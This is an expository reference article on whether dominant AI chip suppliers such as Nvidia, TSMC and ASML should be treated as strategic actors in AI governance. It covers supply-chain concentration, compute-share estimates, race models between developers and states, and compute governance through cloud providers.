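# Whether dominant AI hardware suppliers should be modelled as strategic actors in AI governance

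## What does it mean to model a chip supplier as a strategic actor?

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on accelerators, which are chips made for the large volumes of arithmetic these systems need. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). Few firms sell accelerators, and Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, estimates Nvidia's share at about 86 percent.

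AI governance covers the laws, norms, institutions and company policies through which people try to steer AI's development. Much of it concerns compute, the computing power available for training and running models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas hardware sits in one place, inspectors can count it, and whoever holds it can exclude others. The paper is mainly about how policymakers could use these properties, but a chip's maker can usually withhold it from a buyer too.

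Accounts of AI governance mostly treat states and AI developers, the companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the decision-makers. They treat chip suppliers as sources of compute or as regulated firms. Modelling a supplier as a strategic actor means giving it its own aims and choices, and assuming that it anticipates what governments and customers will do and adjusts to it. Whether this improves an account depends partly on suppliers' role in making accelerators and partly on what the account is meant to explain.

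### How an accelerator reaches an AI developer

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, traces the production of a typical Nvidia accelerator. Nvidia designs the architecture, writes the accompanying software, and lays out the circuits with design programs from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Neither Nvidia nor AMD, its main rival among companies that sell accelerators on the open market, owns a chip factory.

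A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and for the most advanced chips the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to draw the finest features. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply this memory. A company, often TSMC again, then joins the processor and memory in one package. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron build the packages into boards and racks, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. A cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft installs the machines in a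 data centre and rents the compute to AI developers.

According to the annual report Nvidia filed in February 2026, the company may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure parts in periods of growth. Nvidia therefore has to compete for scarce capacity itself before it can sell chips. The report also lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers, so the company that pays Nvidia is often not the one that will use the chip.

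*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network, in which one organisation is upstream of another if the other's AI work depends on something it provides. The same organisation can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in the next. Google, for example, designs accelerators, runs a cloud and trains models. Nvidia also trains models, and is one of the 36 model providers from which Cen and colleagues started their search. Here, "supplier" means any company that sells accelerators or something essential for making them, which includes ASML, TSMC and the memory makers as well as Nvidia.

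Several of the steps are chokepoints, meaning that one or a few parties control them and buyers cannot go around them. How tight a chokepoint is depends partly on market share but also, as Marciniak points out, on how long a buyer needs to qualify a substitute, how much stock buyers hold and how fast someone could build new capacity. In Nvidia's case, software makes switching harder still, since a customer that moves to another chip may have to rewrite programs and retrain engineers.

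### Four ways to represent the supplier

A model here is any simplified account, in equations or prose, of who decides what and what follows from those decisions. The facts alone do not determine which actors to include. Lake and Powell (1999) make this point about world politics in *Strategic Choice and International Relations*. Every actor larger than an individual, including a state, is made up of smaller actors, so the analyst has to make a pragmatic judgment about which groups to treat as single actors. Something assumed in one model may be explained in another.

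A comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference between a given and an actor. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know its weight, the slope and how firmly it sits in the ground. Kicking a person down the hill is a harder problem because the person may dodge or hit back, and will choose between these partly by guessing what the kicker will do next.

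Now take a government that forbids the sale to a rival country of any chip scoring above 60 on some scale of performance. Until the ban, the supplier sold that country 1,000 chips a year, each scoring 100, for a total of 100,000 units of performance. (The figures are invented, and adding up scores is a crude measure of compute.)

If an analyst models the supplier as a fixed condition, the ban acts directly on supply, and sales of the banned chip fall from 100,000 units to zero. The analyst then considers how developers in the rival country cope, perhaps with domestically made chips or more efficient algorithms. This approach is simple and good enough for many questions.

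A model that treats a chip supplier as a regulated party gives it two choices, to obey or to cheat. The analyst can add a motive, for example that the firm breaks the rule whenever its profit from illicit sales, *g*, exceeds the fine, *F*, multiplied by the probability, *p*, that officials catch it (*g* > *pF*). The firm still has only those two choices, and the advice to the government is always to raise *p* or *F*. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to hardware, treating the narrow chip supply chain as a reason why inspectors could monitor production.

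The same firm may also have to check its customers. Chips that it sells lawfully to a distributor in a third country can travel on to the rival, and the government, which does not see the order book, relies on the supplier to notice. That makes the supplier a regulatory intermediary. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) starts from the usual picture of regulation as a relationship between a rule-maker and a rule-taker, and adds a third party that may monitor the rule-taker or help to put the rule into practice. Here the customer is the rule-taker, and how much compute leaks through depends on how carefully the supplier checks. The supplier might not check very carefully, because it earns money on the sales that a careful check would block. Their companion article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, stresses that intermediaries pursue diverse goals and that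 it matters who selects them. Taking those goals into account is already a step towards modelling the supplier as a strategic actor.

A supplier modelled as a strategic actor has more ways to respond to the ban. It can design a new chip that scores 59. If the rival country buys 1,000 of these, it gets 59,000 units, a loss of 41 percent rather than the total loss that the fixed-condition model predicted. If its developers can afford about 1,695, they lose nothing. The supplier can also lobby to raise the threshold from 60 to 80, in which case the model has to include how the threshold is set instead of taking it as given. Finally, it can use the factory capacity that the ban frees to make chips for buyers elsewhere, some of whom may rent compute to developers in the rival country.

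The government can choose its first move by reasoning back from the supplier's likely reply, which game theorists call backward induction. It will then notice that limiting the performance of a single chip does not cap the total, because a buyer can buy more chips. It might add a limit on quantity, or restrict other features of the chip, such as how fast chips exchange data with one another. American controls on sales to China cover several measures at once. Nvidia's report lists total processing performance, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. Officials could have had purely technical reasons for using several measures, but one would also expect officials who foresee redesign to do so, and Nvidia has in fact designed chips to fit the rules.

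The strategic model can give the same answer as a non-strategic one. If a redesign costs more than the sales would bring in, and neither lobbying nor sales elsewhere would change what reaches the rival country, the supplier leaves the market and the rival's purchases fall to zero, as the simpler model also predicts.

Modelling a supplier as a strategic actor also requires more assumptions. In Lake and Powell's scheme, an analyst must specify each actor's available actions, information, preferences, and beliefs about the preferences of others. A chip supplier's preferences alone are hard to specify. A firm that wants the highest profit this year may accept a ban if it can sell every chip elsewhere, but a firm that cares more about keeping foreign programmers on its software for the next decade may spend heavily to fight it. The firm's response also depends on its beliefs, such as whether the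 government will tighten the threshold again as soon as the new chip appears. An analyst can get any of these wrong, and Lake and Powell warn that the freedom to choose actors tempts people to build increasingly elaborate theories of increasingly particular cases.

### When a party earns its own place

Since the choice is pragmatic, it needs some discipline. The four tests below are this reference's working tests. They draw on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of what makes an agent and a game, and on Lake and Powell's view of what models are for, but neither source sets them out in this form. A party should get its own place in a model if:

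1. its choices affect the outcome that the model is meant to explain;
2. it has discretion, in the sense of more than one course of action that it could really take;
3. its aims differ from those of the parties already in the model;
4. it responds to what those parties do, or to what it expects them to do.

Whether a supplier meets the test of effect depends as much on how hard it is to replace as on its size. A server assembler that refused an order would change very little if customers could switch to another within weeks. A refusal by the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines would have a much larger effect, because customers would have no other supplier.

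A chip supplier can have more discretion over some decisions than others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists what firms at the concentrated stages of the supply chain can do: allocate scarce capacity, set licensing terms, change technical interfaces, or decline to serve particular customers and countries. It adds that no actor is fully autonomous, since American designers depend on Asian factories and memory, and those factories depend on foreign equipment. So Nvidia may have wide discretion over who receives its accelerators this year but rather little over how many are made, because TSMC and memory makers limit production. A model of who gets ahead in AI and a model of total chip supply could reasonably treat Nvidia differently.

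Testing whether a supplier has aims of its own guards against double counting. A state-owned chip maker that takes orders from a ministry may greatly influence the outcome but add nothing to a model that already includes the ministry. A private supplier is a clearer candidate if it wants to sell chips to a rival country and its home government wants to prevent those sales.

Market dominance alone does not satisfy the test of response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that economists can analyse a monopoly without game theory as long as no customer is large enough to have leverage over it. The monopolist can work out the most profitable price and quantity without anticipating how any particular party will respond. A dominant chip supplier is strategically interesting because governments can rewrite the rules under which it sells, and because some of its largest customers are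 cloud companies that design their own accelerators and could buy fewer of its chips.

### What the choice does not settle

Calling a firm a strategic actor is a technical claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists want game theory to apply to people, bears, bees, firms and countries alike. An actor in this sense needs only to choose among alternatives in a pattern that can usefully be described as serving some purpose. It does not need to deliberate consciously or have any moral standing.

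Whether to model a supplier as a strategic actor is a separate question from whether to give it a seat in negotiations. A customs agency should model a smuggling ring as a party that watches patrols and changes its routes, but that is no reason to let the ring help draft the customs code. With chip makers, there is a practical case for talks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through its hardware is adoption, and that the hard part is getting manufacturers such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to take part before governments make such mechanisms compulsory. This argument concerns what manufacturers could contribute, so someone could accept it while using a model in which they merely comply. Someone who models them as highly strategic could want them kept out of the drafting for that very reason.

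Moral responsibility is a separate question. Cen and colleagues point out that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce and deploy an AI system, and a model of incentives does not resolve that fragmentation. In the example of the ban, even the simple obey-or-cheat model is enough to show that a firm shipping forbidden chips has broken a rule. The strategic model predicts that the firm will instead redesign its chip to score 59, which breaks no rule. Whether the redesign is wrong depends on what the firm knew about the purpose of the ban and on what a company owes to the spirit of a law, and the model's payoffs include neither.

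## How much of the world's AI computing power depends on one supplier?

Nvidia designed the chips that provide a little over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to January 2026 estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The market share usually quoted for the company, about 86 percent, is higher mostly because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's power over a customer also depends on how soon that customer could get chips from someone else and how badly Nvidia needs its business.

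### Concentration along the supply chain

Economists and competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three firms scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, or about 2.6 for a score of 3,800. American competition agencies treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

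*Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on chokepoints that gives the 86 percent figure, puts the layers of AI production on this one scale.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the most advanced models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three companies together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
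| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not calculated |

The two layers nearest the user, which attract most of the public debate about competition in AI, fall below the 1,800 line, while the steps in making a chip are far above it. The score for model use comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests on to many providers, so it is only a proxy for the whole market. For packaging, the paper squares TSMC's 90 percent share and ignores the small firms that share the rest, so the score is a lower bound. The same method would give accelerators a score of at least 86², or about 7,400, equivalent to roughly one and a third equal-sized firms. The paper does not calculate a score for accelerators because its only data is analysts' estimate of the leading share.

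A high score does not prove market power. The paper cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a firm may have won its share by being efficient, and that the result depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. The paper argues that each layer is a single step with few or no substitutes, which leaves little room to dispute the boundary. This is convincing for extreme-ultraviolet lithography but much less so for accelerators, where the boundary is disputed because a Google chip can replace Nvidia's for some customers and is useless to others.

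### Losing an input and paying more for it

The paper also argues that the threat from a chokepoint is losing the input, not paying more for it. China, for example, produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. In an invented example, a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium. Tripling the price of gallium would raise the cost of the chip by only $2, or 0.02 percent, but without gallium the chip could not be made.

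Let *p* be an input's price, *x* the amount used in each unit of the product, and *C* the product's total cost per unit. The input's share of cost is θ = *px*/*C*, and a small percentage rise in *p* raises *C* by θ times that percentage. When θ is close to zero, the input's price hardly affects the product's cost, and only the input's availability matters.

For accelerators, though, θ is large. The paper notes that hardware dominates the full cost of owning and running an AI system. If accelerators made up half the cost of a data centre, a 10 percent rise in their price would add 5 percent to the total, or $1 billion on a $20 billion project. So the argument holds for gallium but not for Nvidia, which can affect its customers through its prices as well as by withholding chips. Its profit margin also gives it plenty of room to adjust those prices. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI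 demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales.

### A map of who supplies whom

Market shares describe one layer at a time, so Cen and colleagues used public documents to build a network of organisations that shows the links between layers. For each of 36 model providers, they ran automated Google searches month by month from November 2022, combining the provider's name with words such as "partnership", "agreement", "investment" and "acquisition". The searches produced more than 13,000 documents. The researchers then used a language model to extract from each document which organisations were linked, how they were linked, and who was supplying whom. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing those that rarely appear. The researchers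 checked 50 of the recorded relationships by hand and found that 45 were right in every respect, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified from the original page.

Google has the most ties in this network (1,345, against Nvidia's 1,163), but Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream, meaning its customers and their customers (1,817, against Google's 1,773). TSMC ranks first by how far upstream an organisation sits, followed by five chip or data-centre companies that do not include Nvidia. In the compute and hardware part of the network, Nvidia has 165 ties that cross between clusters of organisations, and AMD is second with 48.

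The design of the search must explain part of the gap between 165 and 48, though it is hard to tell how much. Nvidia is one of the 36 starting points, but AMD, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are not, so the program searched for Nvidia's deals directly and found AMD's only in documents about other companies. The search terms also favour deals that companies announce, and companies rarely announce routine repeat orders for chips. The lead over Google is less than 3 percent, which is too small to support a conclusion.

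The network also counts relationships without measuring their size, so a trial partnership can count as much as an order worth billions. The compute and hardware part has an HHI of 540 on the usual scale, the same as if about 18 organisations shared it equally. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give a higher figure, but it would have to be far higher to match the chip-making layers in the table above. The network is useful for tracing a dependency from TSMC through Nvidia to a bank that uses a chatbot, but not for estimating how much compute would be lost if one of those links broke.

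### From chips sold to compute installed

Estimating one supplier's share of the world's AI computing power requires counting chips, including those that never reach the open market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this for the largest designers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, the Nvidia accelerator in widest use in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

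Adding up Epoch AI's estimates chip by chip for the third quarter of 2024 shows how one company can have two such different shares.

| Designer | Compute shipped (thousands of H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832 | 61% |
| Google | 183 | 13% |
| AMD | 169 | 12% |
| Amazon | 132 | 10% |
| Huawei | 45 | 3% |

Nvidia's share of AI computing power is 83 percent, close to the figure usually quoted, if only Nvidia and AMD are counted, which sell to anyone they can legally supply. Its share falls to 61 percent when Google, Amazon and Huawei are included. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is then about 4,200, so by this measure accelerators are roughly as concentrated as high-bandwidth memory and much less concentrated than packaging. These figures are for an old quarter, but Nvidia's share of all compute was still just over 60 percent in the January 2026 estimates.

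These are estimates, and the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable because the company discloses the most, and the Amazon estimates are the least reliable. The conversion to H100-equivalents also relies on the chips' stated specifications. As Epoch AI points out, chips differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability, so an H100-equivalent from one designer may be more useful than one from another, depending on the job. The count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, but both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

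Nvidia's lead looks larger in revenue than in compute. In that same quarter, by Epoch AI's estimates, customers paid about $23.1 billion for Nvidia's chips, and Google paid its supply partners about $2.1 billion for its own. Google got 22 percent as much compute as Nvidia's customers for 9 percent of the money, not counting its own design costs. In the latest accounts, data centres brought in about 93 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, had AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in its most recent quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is more than six times Broadcom's AI chip revenue, but its lead in compute is probably a good deal smaller.

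### Rivals and in-house chips

Google has gone furthest in reducing its reliance on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, equivalent to around 5 million H100s or a quarter of the world total, largely because of its own accelerators, called TPUs (tensor processing units). In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips provide as much compute as 2 million H100s, which is double the previous quarter's total and a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks all designers had sold by the end of 2025.

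Over two years, Google's TPUs have roughly kept their share of the world's AI computing power. Two million is about eleven times the TPU figure for the same quarter of 2024, but the world total has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which also comes to about eleven over two years. Doubling in a single quarter is much faster than that trend, and if it continued for a year, Google's share would rise considerably relative to Nvidia's.

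The larger change may be that Google now sells TPUs to others. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million of them. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September 2026 that shipments for Anthropic were rising, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Amazon also supplies others with its own accelerator, Trainium, and has filled data centres in Indiana with thousands of the chips for Anthropic to use. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* (2026) counted this among "small but meaningful dents" in Nvidia's business. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, says Anthropic now runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. However, an AI developer that moves from Nvidia to Google replaces a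 supplier that mainly sells chips with one that trains competing models.

AMD is the closest to a like-for-like alternative to Nvidia. Peake notes that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to enough AMD GPUs to draw 6 gigawatts of power, though these may not all be delivered. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared each year's best data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They found that Nvidia's lead is narrowing, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market.

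Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's accelerators to Chinese customers because it lacks evidence of significant sales abroad. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Huawei greatly affects what Nvidia can do in China but hardly matters to developers in Europe or the United States.

Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training to inference, the running of finished models for users. Several challengers had targeted inference, including the start-up Groq, whose chips produce answers with very little delay. Nvidia took over much of Groq's team and technology in a deal worth $20 billion.

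### The cost of leaving CUDA

Programmers mostly use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, and through libraries built on it that speed up common AI calculations. Windows Central's *Can Jensen Huang maintain Nvidia's grip on AI as competitors rise* gives the common view that the cost of moving their code to another chip is what keeps developers using Nvidia's.

It keeps some of them there far more than others. Suppose a customer spends *S* on accelerators, a rival's chips would do the same work for a fraction *d* less, and moving the software costs *K* once. Switching pays if *dS* > *K*. With a 20 percent saving and a moving cost of $200 million, a developer that spends $10 billion saves $2 billion and should switch. One that spends $100 million saves $20 million and should stay. (The figures are invented, and a smaller company would have less code to move, but the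 cost rarely shrinks in proportion to spending.)

The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. The developers that have adopted other chips are among the largest buyers of compute, while researchers outside the big companies have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in open research papers, finds that Nvidia is still dominant and that mentions of TPUs fell by 7 percent even as Google's output of them rose sharply. Air Street invests in AI companies, and papers are a poor guide to what happens inside Google, but they are a reasonable source on which chips academics use.

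Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks CUDA itself is the lesser part of the obstacle to leaving Nvidia. In an interview reported in Chinese in 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人*, he says that TPUs handle nearly all of Anthropic's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, but run the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek badly. DeepSeek designed its models for a particular generation of Nvidia chips, and other Chinese companies that release downloadable models have also designed theirs around GPUs. A company that downloads one of these models has a reason to buy Nvidia chips even if it has never written any CUDA code. If Patel is right, better translation software would not be enough to let customers switch, and Google would need popular open models of its own that are built for TPUs.

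### Large customers and scarce parts

Nvidia also depends on a few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the top five cloud companies account for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, though the figure is approximate because many chips go to server makers first. At the level of sales reported in November 2026, that share would average about $11 billion a quarter from each company. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the compute running by then, and much of what they used was rented, so Nvidia's chips often reach AI developers through the cloud companies.

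A buyer of that size has leverage if it can credibly go elsewhere. SemiAnalysis even claims that a customer gains from Google's TPUs before turning one on. A company that could buy from Google can ask Nvidia for better terms. But the threat is weaker in a shortage, because someone else will take whatever chips the customer gives up. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, describes demand as still exceeding supply. Google and Amazon reportedly told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about their own chip plans before making them public, which suggests they are cautious with a supplier they could not easily do without.

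Nvidia in turn depends on its own suppliers, above all TSMC, and could not change foundries quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that its recent GPUs use manufacturing processes tailored to them, such as TSMC's 4NP, so a move would mean adapting the design to another company's factory, assuming another company had the capacity.

Nvidia's rivals also depend on a few suppliers. Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it was forecasting. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that he kept the forecast low because supplies were unreliable and he was unsure whether customers' data centres would be ready in time. A company that switches from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs still needs advanced packaging, about 90 percent of which comes from TSMC, and high-bandwidth memory from the same few makers. In-house chips spread the world's AI compute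 over more designers than the usual market share figures suggest, but they do little to reduce the world's dependence on TSMC, which is greater than its dependence on Nvidia.

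## How do researchers' models of AI governance represent chip suppliers?

Researchers who model AI governance usually treat countries or AI developers as the decision-makers. They tend to treat chip suppliers as part of the conditions under which others decide, although cloud companies sometimes have their own role.

### Races between developers and countries

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, which later researchers have built on, of *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e*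 to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

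In practice, what a team can build depends partly on how many chips it can get, but in this model capability is a matter of luck. The omission matters most in the version where every team knows every other team's capability. There the winner's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent risk. A supplier that sent scarce chips to the runner-up could narrow the lead and so raise the risk, but nobody in the model is in a position to do that. (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager do include the price of compute in a race model of their own.)

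Several later models replace the teams with countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational and put their survival first, and conclude that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) also compares the strategies of states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a geopolitical race, then adds shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, which could give the players a reason to cooperate.

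*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a catastrophe each country loses *C*, which can be more than 1. The winner has an advantage *W* over the loser. If both countries make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap between them and σ is the degree of technological uncertainty. Racing while the other pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ).

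Computing power is one component of Δ, along with research progress and GDP, and a change in Δ can change what the countries do. In one example, the countries are well-informed enemies (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 2). A country that trails by 0.2 has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause, which is worth 0.12. Racing raises its chance to 38 percent, and a victory is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, so racing is worth 0.21. The trailing country therefore races, while the country ahead still does better by pausing. If the countries are level and one pauses, pausing is worth 0.50 to the other and racing is worth 0.45. A mutual pause can then hold, but a mutual race can too if neither trusts the other.

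In this model, a supplier that helped the weaker country catch up could make a pause possible, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, helping the runner-up makes disaster more likely. In both models, anyone who could change the gap between the competitors would matter a great deal.

Roussel and colleagues justify having only two players by pointing out how concentrated the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence are. This is a good reason to leave out most of the world's governments, but not chip suppliers, who are among the parties that control this infrastructure. The additional players they discuss are states.

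Other recent models have companies as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play two to five companies in a repeated race. In each round, a company develops either safely and advances by 1, or unsafely and advances by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but its chance of losing everything rises with the share of rounds it played unsafely. A company can go faster whenever it is willing to take the risk, and never has to wait for hardware. The paper acknowledges that the game does not fully model a real AI company, and says the game's value is that researchers can change one condition at a time and see how the players respond.

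### Compute as something to govern

Chips are much more prominent in work on compute governance, the study of how policymakers could use computing power to steer AI. Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute, and taking each in turn shows most clearly how their paper treats suppliers.

Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Satellites can usually detect a data centre of that size, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also can't show what the computers are doing, so officials would need that information from whoever runs the data centre.

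Compute is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging it. It is also rival, meaning that while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. The power to exclude passes from Nvidia to the buyer, often a cloud company, when the chip is sold. A supplier can refuse to sell someone the next chip, but excludability alone gives it no control over the chips that person already has.

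Compute can be measured by the number of chips and by each chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. Talent is much harder to regulate this way because there is no accepted unit for the ability of a research team.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain, which the paper says strengthens the other three. The paper cites the dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, and how slowly supply can expand. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

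The paper concludes from this concentration that the supply chain is easier to govern. If three companies control the important steps, officials have only three to deal with, but each has more bargaining power because officials cannot turn to a fourth. The passage on concentration describes the companies only by their market shares and does not discuss what they might want. Elsewhere, the paper does discuss the choices of AI researchers, whom it also treats as an input. It notes in a footnote that they can limit access to their talent, and gives the example of the Google employees whose protests led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract.

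Sastry and colleagues describe three things that policymakers could do with compute: see who is developing AI, influence who gets the means to develop it, and enforce rules. They call the second "allocation", and their examples include redistributing AI development between countries and changing the overall pace of progress. Suppliers also allocate, in that they decide who receives scarce chips and when, whether or not a government has a policy. An official who wants to send more compute to universities, for example, is therefore changing a distribution that suppliers have already chosen for their own reasons.

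The paper deliberately defines "policymaker" broadly, to cover not only governments but also people who make decisions at AI companies, standard-setting bodies and coalitions of governments. Chip companies are not among its examples, but the definition does not exclude them. The paper also lists evasion, circumvention and decoupling among the risks of compute governance, which implies that people will react to the rules. It therefore goes further than treating supply as a fixed condition, although it mainly catalogues what policymakers could do rather than predicting how companies would respond.

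### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Some of this work examines the cloud companies that stand between chip suppliers and AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these companies as regulatory intermediaries, much as they require banks to check customers and report suspicious transfers.

Cloud companies would act as securers by protecting models and data from theft, and as record keepers by recording who uses how much compute, which would help officials trace responsibility after an accident. They would act as verifiers by checking customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a job is a large training run, and as enforcers by restricting or cutting off compute for customers that broke the rules.

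Much of this relies on information that the companies already collect for billing. A cloud company can calculate a rough upper limit on the size of a customer's training run by multiplying the speed of the rented chips by the rental time and by the fraction of their capacity the customer is likely to use. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in an American executive order of 2023 (since revoked), would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Few customers could rent that many, so a cloud company would have to watch only a few closely. A customer could try to evade the threshold by splitting a run between several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a bank transfer so that no single payment triggers a report, and suggest that cloud companies share information to catch it.

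The paper accepts that cloud companies may not do all this faithfully. It calls them "both intermediaries and agents", because they pass on computing power from other firms' hardware but also set prices, select customers and decide what services to offer. The main risk it identifies is a cloud company that owns an AI developer or has close financial ties to one. Google owns its AI division, and when the paper appeared, Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic. In such cases both sides profit from rapid progress, which the paper says creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". It suggests outside inspections, whistleblower protection, licences and possibly using antitrust law to limit such partnerships.

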